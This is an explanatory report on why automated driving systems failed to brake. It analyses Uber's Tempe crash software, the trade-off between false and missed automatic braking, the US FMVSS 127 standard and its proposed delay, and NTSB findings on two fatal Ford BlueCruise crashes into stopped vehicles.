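Class probabilities affect the car's driving only if path prediction uses them. The most direct way is to predict a path for each class and weight it by that class's probability. Suppose that 2.5 seconds before impact the probabilities had been 0.6 for bicycle, 0.2 for other and 0.2 for pedestrian. Under Uber's rules, a bicycle would continue up the left lane, an unknown object would stand still, and a pedestrian could keep crossing the road. If prediction used only the most likely class, the planner would receive no path that enters the car's lane, whereas weighting would give it a 20% chance that someone will walk into the lane, which is ample reason to slow down.

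Of the four classes, only "pedestrian" could put Herzberg on a crossing path. If its probability had been 0.02, the planner would have received a 2% chance of a crossing, and a car that brakes for every 2% chance will brake very often. Weighting the predicted paths by class probability accounts for doubt about the label, but it does not correct a rule that is wrong for the object, such as the rule that a bicycle in a lane follows the lane.

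In tests by Ivanovic and colleagues on Tokyo data, a design that combined a separate prediction for each class did worse than Trajectron++, which used only the top label. Its most likely three-second path missed the true one by 0.84 metres on average, against 0.75 for Trajectron++. The researchers attribute this to their training method, in which the predictions for different classes competed to match the same path. The 0.84 figure has a wide margin of error, and the combined design did slightly better on the Lyft data, so the result is weak evidence against weighting class predictions in general.

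HAICU, which receives the probabilities as an input and makes one prediction, reduced the error to 0.65 metres. A version that received only the top label had an error of 0.69 metres. More than half of the improvement over Trajectron++ came from other differences in the design, and about 0.04 metres came from the probabilities. HAICU also lets an engineer change the class probabilities by hand and see how the predicted path changes. A similar test on Uber's software could have shown how much its predictions depended on the label.

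Passing more uncertainty to the planner can also make a car too cautious. Shah and colleagues widened and narrowed the spread of HAICU's predictions before passing them to the planner. When they cut the spread (variance) to a quarter, the simulated car's progress rose from 60% to 70% of an expert driver's, but the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. The margins of error overlap, but the direction is what one would expect, because a planner that has to keep clear of more possible paths makes less progress.

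### Predicting motion without a label

The software could also ignore the label and assume that every object will keep its current speed and direction, which would have worked well in Tempe. At 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg had just entered the left through lane and was walking at about 5.9 feet per second. At that pace she would cover 23 feet by the time of impact, crossing the 13.6-foot left lane and going about 9 feet into the car's lane. This agrees with the damage to the car, which was slightly towards the passenger side. The car was 243 feet away and could have stopped in that distance by braking steadily at about 2.7 metres per second squared.

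With the 14 lidar positions recorded since 5.2 seconds before impact, the illustrative errors would have put the prediction off by about half a metre. With only the four recorded since the label changed at 4.2 seconds, it would have been off by 3.5 metres, most of a lane width. A predictor that ignores labels has no reason to discard positions when a label changes, so it would have removed both faults.

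A constant-speed prediction gives up the useful knowledge that vehicles usually follow their lanes round bends, and sends them straight on. On the Tokyo data, Shah and colleagues found that even the best of its three-second forecasts missed by 1.29 metres on average, about twice HAICU's error. With eight-second forecasts the two methods had nearly equal errors, and on the data behind the driving simulator the constant-speed prediction was more accurate than either trained model. However, Shah and colleagues gave it the same narrow spread, about 14 centimetres, no matter how far ahead it was predicting, so it was often confidently wrong.

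Some trackers use part of the information in an object's label without tying its history to that label. According to its documentation, the *multi object tracker* in Autoware, an open-source driving system, runs its pedestrian and bicycle trackers at the same time so that an object can pass from one to the other, which suits a person pushing a bicycle. But by default, Autoware uses a different type of tracker for cars, trucks and buses, so this arrangement alone would not cover the change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" in the Tempe log.

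Herzberg was an easy case for constant-speed prediction because she was already in the road. The same method predicts that someone 3 metres from the kerb, walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, will be in the road in about two seconds. Most people in that position stop at the kerb, and a car that relied on the prediction would brake for them unnecessarily.

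## Why not brake whenever the system is unsure?

Well before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers worried about cars braking for nothing, so they added a one-second hold on emergency braking, which Uber called action suppression. Uber told the NTSB that software still in development might raise a false alarm and send the car into an extreme manoeuvre.

### A one-second hold

During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take control. Uber expected the operator to step in only if a collision was imminent, and to leave the car alone if the software had misjudged an object. But the NTSB found that the car gave no alert when the hold began, so she could make that judgment only if she was already watching the road.

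Besides the limit of 7 metres per second squared on braking, Uber had a second test for an emergency, which was whether the braking would have to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Engineers call this rate jerk, and people in the car feel a high value as a jolt. At this limit, the car can be slowing at no more than 5 metres per second squared one second after the brakes come on, and it needs 1.4 seconds to reach the full 7.

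The jerk limit made emergencies much more common than the braking limit alone would have. At 43 mph, a car that builds up its braking this slowly travels about 25 metres before it reaches full braking, then another 15 metres before it stops. So if Uber's software first recognized a stationary obstacle less than about 40 metres ahead, which is two seconds' travel, it treated the situation as an emergency and held back the brakes.

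After the second was up, the software checked whether it could prevent the collision within the same two limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard just to soften the impact.

This check could seldom lead to braking, because a situation counted as an emergency only if braking within the limits would not prevent the collision. At 43 mph, the car got 19 metres closer during the one-second wait. The software could pass the check only if the hazard had eased during that second, for example because the object had moved away or a new measurement placed it elsewhere. As a result, the car braked less for more urgent hazards. The NTSB concluded that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

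### What braking at once would have achieved

In Tempe, the hold began 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from Herzberg, based on the speeds in the NTSB's table. The estimates below are simple calculations from that speed and distance, not NTSB findings.

If a car brakes steadily, the square of its final speed equals the square of its starting speed minus twice the braking rate times the distance. Braking from 19.3 metres per second at 7 metres per second squared over 22 metres gives 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22, or about 64. The square root is 8 metres per second, so the car would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39.

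Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the first instant would have broken Uber's jerk limit. Under the limit, braking would have been about 6 metres per second squared when the car reached the pedestrian, and the car would still have been going 35 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed (mph) | Impact energy, compared with the real crash |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 39 | 100% |
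| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 35 | 80% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 24 | 37% |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 | 21% |
| 9 m/s², reached in 0.3 seconds | 12 | 9% |

The last row is close to the car's braking limit. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, or about 9 m/s², and it needed about 8.5 m/s² to stop within 22 metres. Because no car reaches full braking instantly, it would probably still have hit her, but at low speed.

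If Uber had removed only the one-second hold and kept its jerk limit, the impact would have been about 4 mph slower. The car was already slowing a little for its right turn, and if the emergency braking had added to that, the impact speed might have been nearer 31 mph. In either case, the hold by itself explains a fairly small part of the outcome. The jerk limit mattered more, and the software's late recognition of the hazard mattered most. These estimates leave out the extra time a braking car takes to arrive, which would have helped the pedestrian. In the 18 mph case, she would have had another 0.4 seconds, enough to walk about 0.7 metres further across the lane.

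An alert at the start of the hold, 1.2 seconds before impact, would not have helped much either. The operator looked back at the road about a second before impact, so the alert would have gained her only a fifth of a second. After she looked up, she took about a second to reach the steering wheel, and she braked only after the impact. An alert might have been useful to an operator who was watching the road and wondering whether the car had noticed a hazard.

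### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed forward collision warning and AEB, sold as City Safety, could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The car switched these systems off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so signals from one might cause errors in the other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both requested braking.

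Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers varied the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle across 20 versions of the approach, and in each one she walked in a straight line at a steady pace. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking began at 1.4 seconds, even with no response from a driver. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

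Volvo assumed ideal sensors in its simulation, which removes most of the difficulty in a crash like this one. The simulated system detected the pedestrian at 50 metres, as soon as she was fully within radar range and the camera's view. The car was then about 2.6 seconds from impact, and the system had roughly a tenth of a second to recognize a woman in a dark coat, at night, behind a bicycle, and issue a warning. Uber's software had been tracking her for three seconds by that point, and its classification had only just settled on "bicycle".

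Other figures in the NTSB's report also suggest that the simulation was a best case. City Safety could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. According to the report, the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, but an impact at under 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 33 mph.

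Even so, the factory system would have had a chance to respond that Uber gave up. It had its own radar and camera, so it did not depend on Uber's labels or path predictions, and it had no one-second hold. According to the NTSB, Uber removed a layer of safety redundancy by switching these systems off without fully replacing their functions.

Uber solved both compatibility problems within nine months. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would take priority. Volvo's warning and braking systems then stayed on while Uber's software drove.

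Uber also dropped action suppression. The new software braked in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact, and Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. NTSB investigators asked whether the car now braked unnecessarily more often. Uber replied that it had found no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, though it had made other changes at the same time.

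This is weak evidence about faster roads, because Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, against about 29 metres from the 45 mph of the Tempe route. The slower car can wait until an object is much closer, and its sensors can detect it much better, before deciding to brake. On a single loop it also passes the same signs and parked cars every time. Uber gave the NTSB no counts of false alarms before and after the change.

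### Ten false brakings for each real one

False alarms are hard to avoid because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that a car comes upon a vehicle stopped dangerously in its lane once in 100,000 miles. It also passes one roadside structure per mile, such as a sign or an overpass, that looks roughly like a stopped vehicle on radar, and its software mistakes one in 10,000 of these structures for a vehicle. In 100,000 miles, the car passes 100,000 structures and brakes for 10 of them. Even if it recognizes every real stopped vehicle, it brakes unnecessarily ten times for each time it brakes for a real one.

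The software in this example is right about structures 99.99% of the time, but only one in eleven of its decisions to brake is correct.

An engineer can improve this ratio by raising the confidence threshold, the level of certainty a detection must reach before the car acts on it. If the new threshold cuts the errors to one structure in 100,000, the car brakes falsely once for each real stopped vehicle. But if the detections of three in ten real stopped vehicles also fall below the threshold, the car will drive towards those vehicles without braking.

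The software can also wait and look again, as Uber's did. This works well against a detection that comes and goes, because a structure that resembles a vehicle for a tenth of a second will probably soon stop resembling one. It does little against a confident error, because an overpass that resembles a stopped truck on radar will usually still resemble one in the next ten readings. At highway speed, the car travels 30 metres while the software waits.

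The number of false brakings worth accepting depends on who else could stop the car. An attentive driver will brake for nearly all the stopped vehicles. If the driver misses one in a hundred, the software is needed only once in 10 million miles, and over that distance it brakes for nothing 1,000 times. If one of those 1,000 false brakings led to a crash, the system would cause as many crashes as it prevented. A carmaker with these numbers has good reason to make AEB brake only when it is almost certain.

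The trade-off is different for a car with no driver, because nobody makes up for the vehicles that the software misses. Uber's test car was somewhere in between. It was cautious about braking, like a system that relies on a human, but according to the NTSB its operator had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down at the centre console.

The example also treats braking as all or nothing, but a car that is unsure can slow gently and early, so that a false alarm does little harm. If Uber's car had braked at only 2 metres per second squared from 3.9 seconds before impact, about as hard as a driver normally brakes for a traffic light, it would have reached the point of impact a second later, at about 23 mph. By then Herzberg would have walked another six feet and probably been clear of the car.

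Uber's software predicted no conflict at that stage, so it would have needed a rule to slow down for objects with unstable labels near the road ahead. The drawback is that a car with such a rule may slow down for unidentified objects several times on one busy street.

### What false alarms do on the road

A car that brakes suddenly on an open road runs an obvious risk of being hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in which its software was driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB's summary does not include how many of these followed unexpected braking, and any car that stops often in city traffic will occasionally be hit from behind. The record therefore suggests the danger but does not show that false alarms caused these collisions.

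Better evidence comes from complaints, some of which concern heavy trucks. NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints that the AEB had come on with no obstacle in the road. *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article in the truck drivers' magazine *Land Line*, reports that some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane and that the investigation was still active. When regulators asked for comments on a plan to require AEB on heavy trucks, drivers described false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a curve, the kinds of structure in the example above.

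A separate Land Line column, *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, describes a driver whose truck jackknifed and nearly hit the median on a snowy Michigan highway after its emergency brakes came on for no reason. Land Line belongs to an association of owner-operators that opposes the truck requirement, so it has an interest in such stories. The mechanism is still plausible, because a fully loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and hard braking on snow can make the trailer swing round.

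NHTSA has also investigated false braking in passenger cars. In February 2022 it opened one investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, after 354 complaints, and another into Honda's CR-V and Accord. A few months earlier, Tesla had recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could trigger false collision warnings and automatic braking.

None of this shows how often false braking occurs, because the 18 complaints could come from a rare fault or from a common one that few drivers reported. The complaints do show that false braking happens outside the laboratory and can stop a vehicle in a live lane, which creates the kind of hazard AEB is supposed to prevent.

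Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has also prevented crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, expected carmakers' voluntary adoption of AEB to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. That was a forecast, but it suggests that the cautious systems already on the road do more good than harm. It is harder to say how much further a regulator should push them.

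### The US standard for automatic braking

The AEB standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024 is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which Congress had ordered in 2021. In the rule, NHTSA (2024) gives its purpose as reducing deaths and injuries in crashes where the driver does not brake or does not brake hard enough. It covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarizes the main requirements:

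- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph if a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and up to 45 mph if the collision would be with a pedestrian.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

A car approaching a pedestrian at the speed of Uber's car in Tempe would fall just inside the 45 mph limit.

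The tests include a vehicle standing still in the lane. The car must stop short of it without help from the driver at up to 50 mph, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly. This is much harder than what City Safety offered in 2018, which was to prevent collisions at speed differences of up to 31 mph. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops from 31 mph in about 14 metres and from 62 mph in about 55. At the higher speed, it has to start braking two seconds before impact instead of one, when the object is four times as far away and an attentive driver may still be about to change lanes.

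The standard also tests for false activation. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches in the road, and then between two parked cars, and its AEB must not add more than about 0.25 g of braking in either case. These tests will catch a system that is easily fooled by those two scenes, but they cannot show that false alarms are rare. A car that mistakes one structure in 10,000 for a vehicle would almost certainly pass a handful of runs. A tester would need about 30,000 runs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000.

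Carmakers objected mainly to the avoidance requirement. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider. The agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, published in November 2024, accepted some of the petitions' points but left the standard largely unchanged. The group's *Statement on NHTSA's rejection of automatic emergency braking petition* quotes its warning to Congress that driving under the standard would become "unpredictable, erratic". The group also argued that widely used braking technology could not meet the rule. In January 2025 it asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard, and the next month the court put the case on hold while the new administration examined the rule.

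The group's prediction follows from the trade-off. If AEB has to act earlier and at higher speeds, it acts on less certain evidence, so with the same sensors and software it will make more mistakes. But in these statements the group did not estimate the size of the increase, and better sensors or software could reduce it. NHTSA expected the benefits to be far larger than the costs. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report carried in French by Boursorama, gives the agency's earlier estimate as at least 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries prevented each year, for $354 million a year.

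On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking requirements. The deadline would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), NHTSA cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, which performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. The agency also feared that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore be unable to sell them.

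Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed delay unnecessary in a statement quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The group found it odd that the same department was speeding up the arrival of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that NHTSA also invited data on the dangers of unexpected braking and might reconsider its requirements based on that data.

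Several headlines, including the one on NHTSA's own press release, described the deadline as already extended. The extension is only a proposed rule, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the rule final.

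## Why do driver-assistance systems fail to respond to stopped vehicles?

False alarms and missed hazards are hardest to balance when a vehicle is stopped in a lane of fast traffic. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stopped vehicles in separate crashes that killed three people in total. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, in hands-free mode. On 24 February, one car hit a Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. On 3 March, the other hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The NTSB found no sign that either driver or either car's software had braked or steered away.

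Driver-assistance software can fail to respond to a stopped vehicle in three ways. It may not register the vehicle as an object. It may register the vehicle but rate the detection as too uncertain to act on. Or it may detect the vehicle with enough confidence but not slow down, because a design rule excludes that kind of object. Better sensors would help with the first failure, a lower confidence threshold with the second, and a different rule with the third, so it matters which one occurred in each crash.

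### The same speed as a bridge

Radar separates traffic from its surroundings largely by speed. A car travelling at 71 mph closes at 71 mph on everything fixed to the ground, including signs, barriers and bridges. It closes at only 22 mph on a vehicle ahead doing 49 mph, so that vehicle's echo stands out. It closes on a stopped car at the same speed as on a bridge, so speed does not distinguish their echoes.

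The software can also use position to tell a stopped vehicle from a bridge or roadside sign, but at long range the angles are small. At 150 metres, a bridge 5 metres above the road is less than 2 degrees above the road surface, and a sign 5 metres to one side is less than 2 degrees to that side. At 50 metres, each angle is nearly 6 degrees.

Curves make this harder because the software has to work out where the lane goes before it can determine what is in it. The Philadelphia crash happened on a right-hand curve that had a radius of 5,729 feet before construction work tightened it. Even at that original radius, the lane 150 metres ahead would lie more than 6 metres, or nearly two lane widths, to the right of where the car is pointing. A car stopped in the Ford's own lane would at first have appeared well to the right.

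Because of these problems, according to the NTSB, carmakers may delay or withhold AEB for a stationary vehicle when radar is the only evidence. The camera then has to provide the remaining evidence. It can pick out a vehicle's outline by day, but at night it depends much more on the vehicle's lights and on whatever the headlights reach. Ford's owner's manual warns of limited detection of vehicles without tail lights.

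The software has to recognize a stopped vehicle early enough for the car to stop. If the car brakes at 1 g and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up, as the NTSB assumed in its estimates, it needs about 190 feet to stop from 71 mph and about 210 feet from 74.7 mph. At either speed, it has to start braking nearly two seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle.

Braking that starts too late to prevent a crash can still save lives. The NTSB estimates that a car traveling at 74 mph that began braking 146 feet away would hit at about 39 mph. The agency cites a study of rear-end collisions in which the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

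A warning to the driver has to come earlier than automatic braking. In a simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked back at the road took an average of 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a sudden hazard. With braking time added, the driver needs a warning more than three seconds ahead, when a car traveling at 71 mph is still over 330 feet away.

### What Ford designed the car to do

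BlueCruise combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control. Above 65 mph, Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary if the car's sensors have never registered it as moving, so the rule does not apply to a car that the sensors track as it brakes to a halt in a queue. This distinction makes sense because an object the sensors have tracked moving cannot be a fixed structure such as a bridge.

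If a vehicle stopped before it came into sensor range, the system has no record of it moving. The Elantra's recorder shows that it was stationary for at least the last five seconds before impact, and the Ford was about 520 feet away at the start of that period. The Ford's sensors, however good, had little chance of detecting the Elantra while it was still moving.

Ford told the NTSB that it chose this rule to avoid phantom braking. Its representatives said that "an incorrect target selection" is more likely at the long ranges that go with high speeds. The rule does not apply below 65 mph, but the car still slows only if its sensors establish that the object is a hazard.

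The 65 mph threshold is lower than normal speeds on many American highways. The speed limit at the San Antonio crash site was 70 mph, and Ford allows hands-free BlueCruise at up to 80 mph on approved highways. A driver keeping to the speed limit there would therefore have been using a cruise control that ignores any vehicle it has never detected moving. The owner's manual includes a general warning that the system does not prevent crashes but does not mention this rule.

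The exact limit is in some doubt. Automotive Dive, reporting the findings of NHTSA's investigation, puts it at 62 mph (100 km/h). Both cars were going well over 70 mph, so the difference does not matter for these two crashes.

According to the manual, automatic emergency braking (AEB) can respond to moving and stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum. In practice, the confidence threshold limits it. The software rates each detection from the combined camera and radar data from 0 to 5, and AEB requires a 5. Forward collision warning has no set confidence level.

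Ford, whose product was under investigation, also told the NTSB that it would not expect any current AEB system that combines radar and camera to be confident enough to brake in conditions like these. It listed high speed, a stationary vehicle, other vehicles manoeuvring nearby, and darkness. The NTSB concluded that the crashes were "likely outside the capabilities" of the cars' collision avoidance systems. It based this on the speeds at which safety organisations test such systems and did not test it on a track.

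### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia car's BlueCruise module, the computer that processes and records the system's data, saved data every 0.2 seconds for the two seconds before the impact. It also saved one camera image per second. The table combines the NTSB's account of both. The Elantra's distance is approximate, calculated from the Ford's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Ford's speed (mph) | Vehicle ahead, from combined camera and radar data | Elantra's distance (metres) | Camera image |
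|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | Moving, 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right | 64 | Lights or reflectors in the distance |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | Moving, 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right | 57 | |
| 1.6 | 70.9 | None | 51 | |
| 1.2 | 70.7 | None | 38 | |
| 1.0 | 70.9 | None | 32 | The Elantra in the left lane, with what looks like a person on its left |
| 0.6 | 71.5 | None | 19 | |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 13 | |
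| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 6 | |
| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary; collision warning requested | 0 | The Elantra just before impact |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had been ahead of the Ford in the left lane and had swerved around the stopped cars. Two seconds before impact, the Genesis and the Elantra were at nearly the same distance from the Ford, but only the Genesis appears in the data for that moment. That may be because the module records only the vehicle that the software treats as the one ahead. But from 1.6 seconds before impact, the module recorded no vehicle ahead until the Elantra appeared at 0.4 seconds. For at least a second, the software listed no vehicle ahead while the Ford went from about 50 to 20 metres away from a car stopped in its lane.

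The Elantra was not listed for most of the recording. The data do not show why, because the module saved the combined result and not the raw radar echoes. The radar probably received an echo from a car 50 metres ahead, and the software may have discarded it along with echoes from the surroundings, which included a steel barrier along the left shoulder. Alternatively, the radar may not have detected the car.

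The camera data is more surprising. A person can see the Elantra in the image from one second before impact, about 100 feet ahead in the Ford's lane. But the camera system did not register a threat at any point in the recording, and it reported no blockage or fault. The NTSB does not explain why. There was little direct street lighting, and the Elantra stood at a slight angle with its driver's door open and a man beside it, so its outline was unusual. Its centre brake light was off. The saved images are only 120 by 160 pixels, so investigators could not tell whether the other rear lights were on or reflecting the Ford's headlights. The driver of a Toyota Corolla in the next lane told police he had seen the stopped car with its hazard lights flashing.

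At 0.4 seconds, the software recorded the Elantra as a stationary vehicle but gave the detection a confidence of 0, which was too low for AEB to act. The NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from radar alone, since the camera had found no threat.

The 0 shows only that the detection of the Elantra fell short of the 5 that AEB required. It does not indicate how uncertain the detection was, because every entry in the recording is 0, including those for the moving Genesis and for an empty road.

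A lower threshold would have made little difference by then. Braking at 1 g as soon as the Elantra appeared in the data would have reduced the impact speed by only about 5 mph. Braking from one second before impact, when the camera saved its clear image, would have reduced it to about 50 mph. The high threshold explains why the car did not brake at the end, but the software had to start braking by about 1.8 seconds before impact to avoid the collision.

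Ford's 65 mph rule probably did not affect the outcome in Philadelphia either. The Elantra fell under the rule, but the system detected no vehicle for the rule to exclude until 0.4 seconds before impact. The rule also does not seem to explain why the Elantra was missing from the data, because the software listed a stationary vehicle while the car was travelling at 71.7 mph.

A different speed limit in the design did apply to the man standing beside the Elantra, who was the driver of the disabled Toyota Prius in front of it. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help him. Ford's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph, so at 71 mph the car was not designed to respond to him, no matter how clearly its camera detected him.

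### When the vehicle ahead swerves away

Engineers use the term "cut-out" for a situation in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stopped one. This is dangerous partly because the leading vehicle blocks the camera's view, so the software cannot start gathering evidence of the stopped vehicle until the lane clears. The cruise control has also been following the leading vehicle. When that vehicle moves away, the software registers no vehicle ahead until it recognizes the stopped one, and the cruise control may speed up in the meantime.

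The Philadelphia log may contain a trace of this. After the Genesis disappeared from the data, the Ford's speed fell slightly, to 70.7 mph, and then rose in every reading until it reached 72.3 mph at impact. The NTSB describes the speed as nearly constant, but the driver did not touch the accelerator, and the road's slope of about 1% could account for only about a sixth of the increase. Data the car had sent to Ford shows a speed of about 78 mph a minute and a half before the crash and 71 mph in the last half minute. This would fit a cruise control that had slowed behind other traffic and was returning to a higher set speed, although the NTSB does not draw this conclusion.

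The NTSB could not establish whether the Philadelphia crash was a true cut-out, because the recording began too late to show when the Genesis changed lanes. The log shows that two seconds before impact the Genesis was already in the centre lane and slightly beyond the Elantra, so it must have moved out of the left lane a little earlier. The Elantra was therefore in clear view for somewhat more than two seconds but no more than five, because the road's curve and crest would have hidden it from the Ford's driver any earlier, even on an empty road.

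If the true figure was close to the minimum, the software had only a few tenths of a second to find the Elantra, identify it as a vehicle and reach the highest confidence before it was too late to stop. A system that needs several consistent readings before it acts could easily have used up that time. But the software could still have reduced the impact speed considerably in the remaining time, which was more than a second, so this delay does not explain the whole failure.

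The Ford's speed made all of this worse. At 45 mph, the work zone's speed limit, it could have stopped in about 80 feet. Its cruise control would have been allowed to slow for a stationary vehicle, and its driver would have had a clear view of the Elantra's position for up to 7.9 seconds. The Ford also would not have been gaining on the Genesis, which the NTSB estimates was doing 48 or 49 mph. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the Ford would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to reduce the severity of the crash.

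### San Antonio: a clear road and little data

In its final report, the NTSB rejected the interpretation that the San Antonio crash was a cut-out. Its preliminary account had made the crash look like one, describing a witness ahead of the Ford who changed lanes to avoid the Honda and then, in her rear-view mirror, saw another vehicle hit it. She estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed between her lane change and the crash. Even if it was only 5 seconds, the Ford was still about 550 feet from the Honda when she moved over. The road was straight, the Ford's driver did not report seeing any other vehicle, and investigators concluded that the Ford had not been directly behind hers.

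This makes the San Antonio crash the better test of how the car handled a stationary vehicle. The Ford had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at its speed. Street lights lit the lanes, and the weather was dry. The witness did not remember seeing any lights on the Honda, but a laboratory examination of one of its rear bulbs showed that either the brake light or the parking light was on at impact. The manual's warning about vehicles without tail lights therefore probably doesn't explain the failure.

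The BlueCruise module saved no data from this crash, so there is no record of what the camera and radar detected. Two other computers in the car recorded the last five seconds, and their data show that AEB was switched on but the car never requested it.

The NTSB takes this to mean that the system did not detect a hazard ahead. That is equally consistent with the software never listing the Honda and with the software listing it with a confidence of 4. The missing module was also the only one that recorded collision warnings. The driver told Ford he did not remember any alerts, but this is weak evidence that the car gave no collision warning, because it had alerted him twice in the 30 seconds before the crash for looking away from the road.

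The car was travelling at 74.7 mph, well above the limit in Ford's rule, and the Honda had stopped before it came within range. Adaptive cruise control would therefore not have slowed for the Honda, even if the software had been certain that it was a vehicle.

The rule could have mattered more here than in Philadelphia. If the software had identified the Honda at 150 metres, the range within which the module reports vehicles, the Ford would have had about 4.5 seconds and could have stopped by braking steadily at 3.7 metres per second squared. That is nearly twice as hard as a driver normally brakes for a traffic light, but far less than in an emergency stop. Without the sensor data, nobody can tell whether the software could have recognized the Honda at that distance.

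In the Philadelphia crash, the software did not list the Elantra until it was too late, and then rated it too low for AEB to act. In the San Antonio crash, the 65 mph rule prevented the cruise control from responding, but why AEB did not respond is unknown. Ford's general statement about confidence is a plausible explanation, though no data from that car supports it.

### Track tests at lower speeds

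The Mach-E did well in independent tests before these crashes, but the test speeds were much lower than the crash speeds. The NTSB compared the test protocols in use when the cars were built. For a stopped vehicle ahead, NHTSA's consumer rating programme tested AEB at up to 25 mph and collision warning at up to 45 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested AEB at up to 25 mph, and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tested at up to about 50 mph.

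In April 2025 the Insurance Institute published a new protocol that raised its test speed to 43 mph. A car needs about three times as much braking distance at 43 mph as at 25 mph, and about three times as much again at 74.7 mph, the speed in the San Antonio crash. A system that does well at 43 mph can recognize a stopped car from the distance needed at that speed, but may not be able to do so from three times as far away.

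Euro NCAP also has cut-out tests, in which the vehicle ahead moves aside two or three seconds before a collision would occur, close to the times in Philadelphia. But the tests go no faster than 56 mph, and the vehicle that comes into view is moving, so radar can use its speed to distinguish it from stationary surroundings, which it can't do with a stopped car. Euro NCAP had not run these tests on any Mach-E.

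The poor results in NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models are consistent with what Ford said about current systems, although the reported results are not specific to stationary vehicles or Ford.

### The federal investigation of BlueCruise

NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024 after reports of the two crashes and confirmed that BlueCruise was on just before each one. In January 2025 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports.

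Those totals are a poor measure of how often BlueCruise fails to respond to stopped vehicles, because they cover many kinds of complaint and include other Ford vehicles used for comparison. Ford said that roughly three dozen of the reports involved crashes, nine of which involved hands-free BlueCruise, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (February 2026).

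Far fewer crashes resemble the two fatal ones. The first stage of the investigation found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, and two of these involved a Mach-E with BlueCruise. Together with the two fatal crashes, that makes four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise. NHTSA (2025) gave the same count in the information request it sent to Ford in June.

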